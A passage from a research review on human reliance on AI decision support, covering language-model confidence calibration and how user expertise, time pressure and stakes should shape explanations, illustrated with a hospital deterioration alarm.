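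This can lead people to rely on themselves when the AI is right. Among people who received the AI's advice before making a final decision, those with poorer calibration were more likely to reject correct advice, probably because they had become too sure of their own answers. The experiment had no group that worked entirely without the AI, so some of the shift could have come from practice.

Other experiments found that people's confidence can change without a change in their accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, whichever explanation they saw. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. Asking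 nurses how confident they feel therefore does not measure how well they decide. Feedback on their past decisions would probably help more, though on a ward the outcome may take a day to appear.

### Confidence that language models state

A language model will give a percentage if someone asks how sure it is, but it produces that percentage as text, like the rest of its answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about science, logic, reading and other subjects. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

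Models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern the average conceals. On questions that required a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. A clinician is most likely to want a second opinion on a hard case, where stated confidence is likely to be most inflated. On these lifespan questions, reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

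ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been in a particular place. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Choosing at random among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, close to the 0.105 of the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Larger models generally did better, but the worst score came from one of Google's more recent models, so a hospital can't assume that an update improves calibration.

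Small models can be even worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This matters to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep patient data in the building.

The problem seems to lie partly in how models report confidence, not only in what they can detect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but its stated confidence is almost unrelated to that signal. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut the calibration error of one model's stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy stayed at about 35%. The model still got most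 questions wrong, but it now reported low confidence when it did.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests, so the exact scores are a poor guide to a current product. A hospital can test a model itself by collecting a few hundred past cases with known outcomes, having the model give an answer and a confidence figure for each, and comparing those figures with how often the answers were right. Recalibration can correct large gaps if they are consistent. If the model gives about the same confidence for right and wrong answers, recalibration cannot make the figure informative, and the hospital should leave it off the screen.

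## Adjusting for the user's expertise

The same explanation can help one user and mislead another, depending on their domain expertise and AI knowledge. Domain expertise is skill in the decision itself, such as judging whether a patient is getting worse. AI knowledge is an understanding of how models work, what their outputs mean and where they tend to fail.

A senior clinician usually has a lot of domain expertise and little AI knowledge, while the data scientist who built the model has the reverse. An experienced loan officer resembles the clinician, although years of working with credit scores may have taught her for which applicants the scores are unreliable. A trainee may have little of either. However, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) describes a growing gap between new staff who understand AI but not yet the job, and older experts with the opposite strengths.

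Clinical and technical expertise help users catch different errors. Suppose the ward patient's lactate is 3.0 because he had a seizure an hour ago. An experienced nurse knows that a seizure can raise lactate for a short time, so she can discount the part of the predicted risk that comes from lactate. The data scientist probably couldn't do that, but he might know that the training data contained few patients like this one.

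Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they judged incomes and biographies with an AI's help. Those who overrode the AI relied on a strong view of the answer, a sense of which facts should matter, or an awareness of AI's limitations. The first two come mainly from domain knowledge and the third from AI knowledge. Feature attributions still led the group to over-rely on the AI, even though 42% of participants considered themselves experts with machine-learning tools.

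### Finding out what a user knows

Job titles can be a poor guide to skill. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Without AI help, the trained tutors were right 70% of the time and the others 71%. Everyone had just taken the same short training, which may have closed any gap between the groups.

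Experts also vary widely in how well they understand AI output. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), eight experts and twelve novices used AI for a data-analysis task. The experts' average score for understanding the result was more than twice the novices', but three of the eight experts scored zero. Finished work doesn't reliably show understanding either. Half of the novices produced a program that ran from start to finish, compared with two of the eight experts, but only one novice in ten could explain which inputs the resulting model used.

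Self-ratings measure how expert people feel. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses "experts" for people who rate their own expertise highly, and warns that the word does not imply professional skill. Asking people whether an explanation is easy to use doesn't reveal who needs help either. In Bhattacharya and Vanherwegen's cardiovascular chat experiment, described earlier, people new to conversational AI benefited less than others but did not report a significantly different workload.

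A direct test is better. To measure domain expertise, a hospital can give each user 20 past cases with known outcomes and no AI advice. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run will usually score between 50% and 90% on such a test, so it can separate strong users from weak ones but cannot rank them finely. Two questions can give a first idea of AI knowledge:

- "Lactate contributes +1.6 to this patient's score. What would the risk be with a lactate of 2.0?" (The attribution alone doesn't tell you.)
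- "The model gave a patient a 35% risk, and he stayed well. Was it wrong?" (Not necessarily.)

Once the system is in use, the hospital can also check how often each person's overrides turn out to be right. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that infers expertise from the wording of a question and the user's typing, then adapts the answer. A hospital would need to check that such a system doesn't mistake a senior doctor writing in a second language for a beginner.

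Labels such as "expert" and "novice" are approximate, because a person's expertise varies from case to case. In one of Simkute's imagined newsroom scenarios, an experienced journalist has to choose a photograph of South Africa's president, but she is a novice at this decision because she does not know what he looks like.

### Experts check, novices may only be persuaded

Experts tend to reason forward, from the findings to a conclusion. In 1986, Vimla Patel and Guy Groen observed this in cardiologists who correctly diagnosed a difficult case of heart infection. Novices more often reason backward, starting from a guess and looking for findings that support it. Simkute draws a similar contrast from later research, in which experts recognize familiar patterns while novices test one hypothesis at a time.

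A why explanation affects experienced and new users differently. An experienced nurse who has already noticed fast breathing and clammy skin can compare the model's reasons with her own. A new nurse may start from the model's conclusion and look only for evidence that supports it, which is a form of confirmation bias. She may then find the explanation convincing without having tested it.

Experience seems to make people less willing to follow an AI. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite research in which less experienced child-welfare workers followed risk scores more closely than senior workers, who investigated further. Skilled quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed good advice on 3.9% of opportunities and followed bad advice on 1.7%.

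The tutoring experiment measured both errors in both groups, using an AI that was right 80% of the time. In this table, the rows with AI advice are averages across four screens, one with the advice alone and three with explanations.

| Share of wrong answers | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, advice hidden | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, advice shown | 70% | 80% |
| AI right, advice hidden | 25% | 22% |
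| AI right, advice shown | 18% | 11% |

The paper's own averages for over-reliance are 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for non-tutors, and its averages for under-reliance are 19.5% and 13.1%. These figures understate the AI's influence because they include the screen that showed no advice. The tutors resisted bad advice better but also rejected more good advice. Because the advice was usually good, they ended up less accurate (72% against 76%). They were also 17 years younger on average, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

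Written reasons made both the tutors and the other participants follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Over-reliance rose from 66% with the advice alone to 75% with written reasons among the tutors, and from 76% to 80% among the others. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect on either kind of error. Neither type of explanation significantly improved accuracy, but both added several seconds to each decision. Professionals, too, may be persuaded by a fluent explanation instead of checking it.

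### When help becomes a burden

Explanations that beginners need can hinder experts. Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller named this the expertise reversal effect in a 2003 article of the same name. In their research on trade apprentices, beginners learned better when text accompanied a diagram, while more experienced apprentices learned better from the diagram alone. People who already understand a diagram still have to read the text and relate it to what they know, which uses attention without adding information.

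*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern when participants rated their familiarity with each problem. They judged the AI's answer most accurately without an explanation when they knew the answer immediately, but did much better with one when they could not solve the problem. This suggests that an explanation should depend on the case as well as the person. However, the participants sorted the problems themselves, so the familiar ones may have differed in other ways.

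*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Teams of people and AI agents scored 125 on average without explanations and 114 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The paper suggests that explanations interrupt experienced users. Cognitive load is the usual explanation for expertise reversal, but the paper found no difference in it.

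A senior nurse may need only "Lactate 3.0, breathing rate 26", with more detail behind a button. A new nurse may also need a sentence explaining what lactate indicates, which the hospital can remove once she knows this.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested experienced people on realistic versions of their own jobs. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap coloring the areas of the image that most affected the score.

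| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of correct judgments on images with a defect or lesion and the percentage on images without one. Heatmaps raised it in both experiments. The factory workers became better at telling right advice from wrong, while the radiologists followed more advice of both kinds and gained because most of it was right. The radiologists' gain came from healthy X-rays, where, judging from the figures, correct answers rose from about 68% to 77%. Radiologists found 90.4% of lesions both with and without heatmaps.

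The drop in how often radiologists overruled the AI is uncertain. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, and the paper reports no significance test for the drop. The factory result also depends on five wrong predictions, but that improvement was statistically significant.

Domain expertise probably doesn't explain why the factory workers checked the AI so well. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who lacked that expertise, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. A likelier reason is that the workers had a picture of a faultless board, so they could see whether the highlighted part looked different. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspicious shadow. If this is right, a designer can partly make up for missing expertise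 by giving users something to check the explanation against. For example, the ward's screen could show yesterday's lactate beside today's.

Other medical studies give mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Familiar reasoning may also increase trust without making errors easier to find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* tested displays for judging how far a cancer has spread. Radiologists most trusted the explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, but it increased their cognitive load. A simpler display let them check individual lesions, which helped them detect errors.

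### Specialists and other doctors

Another radiology experiment compared local with global explanations and included non-specialists. In 2022, 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six of them. The local explanation was a box around the suspicious area. The global explanation was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, which doctors could compare with the patient's. Despite its name, this global explanation is closer to an explanation by similar cases than to a how explanation.

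Doctors who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 93% of the time when the advice was right, compared with 85% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 24% and 26%, too close to distinguish. Doctors who saw boxes also accepted advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

The confidence level at which the boxes helped depended on the doctor's expertise. When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes only if its stated confidence was high (80% to 94%), and radiologists only if it was low (65% to 79%). The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially skeptical of typical X-rays when confidence was low. But the boxes were also more precise at high confidence, so the stated confidence may not be the cause. Of the 220 participants, 166 were residents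 still in training, so the study compares specialties more than levels of seniority.

The radiologists distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice more clearly than the other doctors did. On a scale from −4 to 4, the radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than incorrect advice, while the other doctors rated it 0.4 points more useful.

### Designing for expert strategies

Simkute's framework starts from the way people already make decisions and looks for explanation features that support it. It also takes risk and time pressure into account. The parts that concern expertise are roughly these:

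| How the user works | What to provide |
|---|---|
| Expert recognizes patterns in context | Detailed data, including noise and unusual cases |
| Expert decides what to examine next while searching | Free access to any data point |
| Expert imagines how a situation could develop | Inputs that the user can change |
| Novice does not yet know what matters | Inputs in order of importance, with a guided path |
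| Novice is still learning | Ways to question the output and get feedback |

The thesis cites weather forecasters who rejected computer-generated figures as "too smooth" because they showed the main trends without the noise. A senior nurse might similarly want to see every breathing rate from the past day, since a steady climb to 26 can mean something different from a single jump to 26.

The framework is a set of reasoned proposals, drawn largely from research on older forms of automation. Simkute illustrated it with imagined newsroom scenarios and developed design ideas in workshops, but did not test whether it improves decisions. The framework also assumes that domain experts are new to AI. In Simkute's interviews, some scientists had so much trouble installing and running AI software that they had not yet thought about explanations. Another scientist knew of an explanation feature but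 kept checking outputs by hand, because the feature gave an accuracy figure without context. Users like these may need training before they need better explanations.

### Explanations tailored by a language model

A language model can easily write a different explanation for each user. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) tested a system that chooses the tone, format and level of detail of such explanations. In one of two tasks, the system explained a plan that divided construction work between robots and a person. The 32 participants rated an explanation written for their group, chose the settings they preferred, and then rated a second version. They rated tone, format and detail separately, and the table shows counts of how those ratings changed in the construction task.

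| Group | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (15) | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Non-experts (13) | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Domain experts (4) | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The AI experts apparently benefited most. The four domain experts liked the second version less, even though it followed their own choices. However, they had rated the first so highly that their ratings had little room to rise. No group received an untailored second explanation, so the gains may have come partly from reading about the same plan twice. The experiment measured participants' opinions rather than their decisions.

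Five computer scientists then tried to identify the intended audience of each explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time for the construction task and 62.4% for a farming task, compared with about 33% for random guessing. For farming explanations meant for non-experts, they were right only 23% of the time. This was partly because the study combined every audience with every tone, so half of the explanations for non-experts were written under instructions to sound technical.

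### A default for each kind of user

The advice on AI knowledge is mostly inference, because research has concentrated on domain expertise. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that domain expertise was the personal characteristic studied most often.

| Domain expertise | AI knowledge | Example | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Senior clinician, loan officer | Short why explanation, with the underlying data on request | Gain from heatmaps measured in two jobs; data on request inferred |
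| Low | Low | Trainee | Why explanation beside something to check it against, and a rule for when to ask a colleague | Gain from heatmaps measured in the factory task; the rule and use in other jobs inferred |
| Low | High | Data scientist | How explanation with what-if controls and results for each patient group, for auditing only | Inferred |
| High | High | Clinician who develops models | Short why explanation, with how, what-if and calibration details on request | Inferred |

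The default for trainees is the riskiest because it depends on their having something to check the explanation against. If the screen cannot provide that and no senior colleague is available, written reasons may do little except make wrong advice more convincing. The hospital might then do better to show the advice with a well-calibrated risk estimate and without the reasons, although none of these experiments tested that choice with trainees.

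## Adjusting for time pressure

Different kinds of time pressure call for different explanations. Under a hard deadline, the user must decide by a fixed moment, and anything she hasn't read by then is wasted, so the explanation has to be short enough for even the slowest readers to finish. In other situations, such as when a patient may be having a stroke, there is no fixed deadline but every second of delay can do harm. An explanation then has to improve the decision enough to justify the time it takes to read.

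The third kind of time pressure is a heavy caseload, where time spent on one patient leaves less for the others. If a nurse answers 40 alarms in a shift and an explanation adds 30 seconds to each, the explanations take up 20 minutes. But a confidence explanation can help her decide which alarms deserve more of her time.

### What people skip

To use a why explanation, a nurse has to read it, compare it with what she knows about the patient and decide whether any mismatch matters. Reading two values in the explanation takes seconds but checking them at the bedside takes minutes, so a nurse in a hurry will probably drop the checking first. She is then left with the advice and an impression that good reasons support it.

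*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes AI advice as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust with effort. People in a hurry may stop adjusting early, so their answers stay closer to the advice.

Researchers disagree about how firmly the evidence links time pressure to reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link as robust enough to test a new measure of reliance against it, by giving people either one hour or four for a programming task. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise their answers usually made them follow the AI less. Anchoring could also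 explain that result, since they already had their own answers.

More time is not always better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice.

People skip explanations even without time pressure. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out. After the AI's suggestion appeared, they took a median of 5.9 seconds to make their final decision. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation, telling participants to choose the incorrect option. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. All of them had already chosen the same answer as the AI. Across the whole study, participants spent about half the usual time on the final decision when their first answer matched the AI's.

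The study presented the same feature attributions in three formats. The table compares each format to giving no explanation. The last column covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first choice.

| Format | Time on final decision | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting in the data table | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
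| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The odds are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for text runs from 2.0 to 21.7) and apply to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. Text also did little to help inexperienced people tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and in 73% when it was wrong.

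An explanation may therefore persuade people who have not examined it, because its presence alone suggests that the AI has reasons. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) offers some support for this. Explanations made people follow the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and did not make them more accurate. Only the most persuasive version clearly slowed people down, so the others apparently made people follow the AI more without much extra reading. If so, an explanation that nobody has time to read can still make wrong advice more convincing.

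### Advice before or after the user's own answer

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the timing of advice matters when people are in a hurry. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to fictional aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned a full point, and a correct one that treated fewer symptoms earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It always gave a short explanation, which named a further symptom that followed from the rules and pointed to the recommended medicine.

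In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. People could keep working after the second clock reached zero and turned red, so the pressure was more like that of a heavy caseload with a target time than that of a hard deadline. Each cell in the table gives the result without clocks, then with them. The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

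| AI help | Average score | Seconds per alien | Copied flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Before the person's answer | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture of these | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without time pressure, the three forms of help did not differ significantly in score, speed or over-reliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first, but they also copied more flawed advice. Their rate of copying it rose significantly, from 41% without time pressure to 59% with it (p = 0.008). Scores barely fell, partly because half of the flawed advice still earned half a point. Copying flawed advice would do more harm in a job where any wrong advice is dangerous.

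The AI was also more useful under time pressure. Seeing its advice first added 11 points without a time limit and 23 points with one. A hospital should therefore not respond to over-reliance by withholding advice from busy staff.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant rise in over-reliance with clocks when advice came first (51% without clocks and 56% with them). Participants alternated between blocks with and without clocks, and they kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, which may have hidden an effect.

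People also differed in how they traded speed against accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups, over-reliers and the rest, by how often they copied flawed advice. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers in the random-mixture condition scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first, although answering first took longer. The other group scored about the same either way and was faster with the advice first.

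This comparison was exploratory and used only part of the sample, so it is a reason to try adapting the order to the user, not proof that doing so works. The paper also reports that over-reliers were faster overall, but the correlations it gives (−0.04 and −0.02) are far too weak to be consistent with its p-values. Personality questions did not reliably identify over-reliers, so a hospital would have to observe behavior, for instance by including a few wrong recommendations in a training exercise.

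On the ward, the screen could prompt the nurse to enter a judgment on difficult cases before it shows the model's advice. When people in the experiment worked against a clock, answering first took them about 14 seconds longer per alien, a delay that would be hard to justify for every alarm. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment shows the effect of answering before seeing the advice, not the effect of the explanation.

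### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues tested professionals under a much tighter limit. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. For half of the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image. The table shows their average error in percentage points.

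| | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI reduced errors overall, and the countdown increased them significantly only when the pathologists worked alone. AI advice may therefore prevent some of the errors caused by hurrying, but the difference in the countdown's effect with and without AI could be due to chance (p = 0.46 for the interaction).

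To measure reliance, the researchers compared each person's first estimate, made alone, with the AI's estimate and the person's final one:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40% and she settles on 30%, her reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This increase is small and would move her final answer about one point closer to the AI's if their estimates started 20 points apart.

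The researchers also counted harmful changes of mind. They checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells needed for a form of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), participants changed a correct judgment to a wrong one that matched the AI's wrong advice. Correct advice led them to fix 29 wrong judgments. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more common.

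The paper concludes that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because the average error in the harmful cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. But there were 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so this difference could easily be chance. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image, since no group repeated the task without AI.

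Everyone who had the AI's estimate also saw similar examples and markings on the cells the AI had detected, so the experiment can't show whether these explanations helped. Ten seconds also left little time to study them. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens, not from a countdown. Someone with many specimens can spend five seconds on an easy image and two minutes on a hard one. The result is therefore better evidence about strict deadlines than about understaffed wards.

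### Choosing a type and a level of detail

Short why explanations have the advantage of being quicker to read. In Herm's X-ray experiment, which set no deadline, students took about 35 seconds per image with why explanations and 52 seconds with how explanations.

In *From Facts to Foils*, 17 participants recruited through personal contacts looked at slides of six puzzling events in automated homes and offices, such as a locked meeting-room door. For each event, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation by preference. They tended to prefer causal explanations when the scene involved time pressure and counterfactuals when it didn't, especially when the counterfactual named something they could do. They rated the wording of causal explanations as much clearer (4.24 against 2.94 on average), which may be why they preferred them when imagining being in a hurry.

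A study of 17 people is weak support for a design rule. In any one scene, at least 13 of them would have to prefer the same explanation for a test to rule out an even split in the wider population. Causal explanations did best in the earliest scenes, so unfamiliarity with the task may have mattered as much as urgency. The participants also made no decisions under real time pressure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to relate detail to time more generally. A chart in its 2020 draft report plotted the time available for a response against the detail of the explanation, with examples ranging from an emergency weather alert to debugging a system. The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), omits the chart but keeps the two examples in the text. It describes explanations by level of detail,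 degree of interaction and format.

The alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" combines an instruction with a two-word reason. It leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, but almost anyone can understand it and act at once. Someone debugging a system has time to study its internal steps and may want to ask follow-up questions.

Dropping the chart makes sense because time alone does not determine how much detail people need. In their NIST guidance, Phillips and colleagues note that extra information may help when people have started to ignore alerts after too many false alarms. The ward has this problem, since about 65 in 100 alarms at the 35% level are false. "Check patient now: lactate 3.0, breathing rate 26" takes little longer to read than "Check patient now" and gives the nurse something to check. The guidance is based on reasoning and examples, so a hospital would still need to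 time its own staff with the message.

### Moving explanations out of the urgent moment

Much of what a user needs to know can wait until after an emergency. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to recognize a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car has not recognized the cyclist and that she must take over. Crash investigators need a detailed record of why the car did not slow down, but showing it to the driver would overwhelm her.

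The ward can divide its explanations in a similar way.

| Type | Before or after the alarm | On the alarm screen |
|---|---|---|
| How | Training | A warning if the model is unreliable for this patient |
| What-if | Planning on the morning round | Nothing |
| Why | Full reasons saved for review | One or two main reasons |
| Confidence | Training on what the figure means | The risk, with the event named |

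"How" explanations are the same for every patient, so it is reasonable to give them during training. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who had learned a model's weights predicted its output about as well from memory as with the weights on the screen. The warning about ventilators should still appear on the screen, since a tired nurse may forget it.

What-if explanations are more useful while there is still time to plan. Suppose a 70-year-old has a breathing rate of 22 and a lactate of 2.0 on the morning round, which gives a risk of 12%. A what-if explanation shows the team that the alarm would sound if breathing rate alone rose to 30, or if lactate alone rose to 3.5. They can then agree whom to call and what to examine if either happens, so the nurse doesn't have to work it out overnight.

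The full why explanation can wait for a review of missed or false alarms, but a button on the alarm screen should still open it. The US criterion on independent review concerns the clinician using the recommendation, so a saved record alone would probably not meet it. For the later review, the software should save the readings, the model version and the exact text the nurse saw. If the laboratory corrects the lactate result the next day, or the vendor updates the model, recalculating the explanation could give reasons she never saw.

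## Adjusting for what is at stake

The stakes of a decision are the consequences of getting it wrong. To choose which explanation to show, a designer needs to know how serious those consequences are, who bears them, whether anyone can undo them, and whether false alarms do as much harm as misses. Calling the decision "high-stakes" is not specific enough to guide that choice.

On the ward, a patient can die if staff miss that they are deteriorating. A false alarm takes perhaps 20 minutes of a doctor's time and may make another patient wait longer. A nurse who isn't sure whether to call can often check the patient again in half an hour, so her first decision is partly reversible. A surgeon can't put back healthy tissue, so any checking has to happen before the operation.

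### Where the alarm threshold comes from

The costs of the two errors determine how high the risk should be before the alarm sounds. Let p be the patient's risk, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is therefore worth sounding when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

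p > F / (F + M)

The ward's threshold of 30% comes from giving a false alarm a weight of 3 and a miss a weight of 7, since 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3. If the hospital decided that a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%.

The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and that M counts only harm that an alarm could prevent. If doctors could help just half of the patients who were about to deteriorate, M would fall from 7 to 3.5 and the threshold would rise from 30% to 46%.

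The threshold also depends on whose costs the designer counts. Suppose a lender loses $9,000 when a borrower defaults and $1,000 in profit when it rejects someone who would have repaid. Counting only its own losses, it should reject anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. If it also counts the $2,000 that a wrongly rejected applicant loses, a wrong rejection costs $3,000, and the threshold becomes 3,000 / 12,000, or 25%. An applicant with a 15% risk is rejected only because the lender left out applicants' losses. A feature attribution wouldn't reveal this, so a how explanation for an auditor should include the threshold and the costs behind it.

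### Which cases need a closer look

A nurse can sometimes do better by examining the patient before deciding whether to follow the alarm. If the examination showed for certain whether the patient would deteriorate, the nurse would avoid the expected loss of the better choice without it. For the patient with a 35% risk, calling the doctor has an expected loss of 0.65 × 3 = 1.95, and not calling has an expected loss of 0.35 × 7 = 2.45. The examination would therefore reduce the expected loss by 1.95.

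| Risk | Costs 3 and 7 | Saved by examination | Costs 1 and 20 | Saved by examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No alarm | 0.14 | No alarm | 0.40 |
| 5% | No alarm | 0.35 | Alarm | 0.95 |
| 10% | No alarm | 0.70 | Alarm | 0.90 |
| 20% | No alarm | 1.40 | Alarm | 0.80 |
| 35% | Alarm | 1.95 | Alarm | 0.65 |
| 80% | Alarm | 0.60 | Alarm | 0.20 |

The examination saves most near the threshold. If it costs 0.8 in staff time, it is worthwhile for risks between about 11% and 73% with the first pair of costs, but only between 4% and 20% with the second. So making misses more costly doesn't make every alarm worth more scrutiny. At 35%, a nurse who faces costs of 1 and 20 should call the doctor without examining the patient further. Patients at 5% or 10% now need a closer look, although the original threshold would not have triggered an alarm for them. A real examination is less reliable than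 this imaginary one, so it would save less and be worthwhile for a narrower range of risks.

By the same reasoning, the system should display the uncertainty in an estimate when it could change the decision. The earlier interval of 18% to 57%, based on 20 similar patients, crosses a threshold of 30%, so the nurse should see it. With a threshold of 5%, the whole interval would lie above the threshold and would not change her decision. If only 1 of the 20 patients had deteriorated, the interval would run from about 1% to 24%, which would matter at a threshold of 5% but not at 30%.

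A low threshold also needs explaining. A nurse who reads "Alarm on. Risk 8%" may reasonably think the software is broken, since 92 in 100 such alarms are false. The screen could add, "The alarm starts at 5% because missing a sick patient is much worse than an unnecessary call."

### Whether high stakes make people check

An explanation helps only if the person making the decision uses it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people choose whether to over-rely on an AI by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this account, explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone.

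They tested the idea in five experiments with a total of 731 people recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people in a pilot achieved alone. The explanation was usually a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

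The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighted paths made no notable difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that they would help in the medium ones. The paths reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone.

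Two more experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check, and over-reliance fell more when checking was easier. For example, a list of directions ("left, up, right") is harder to check than a highlighted path, and a mistake is more obvious when the path turns blue after crossing a wall. In the fourth experiment, 114 people over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them more money. The last experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to 76 people, who valued them more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

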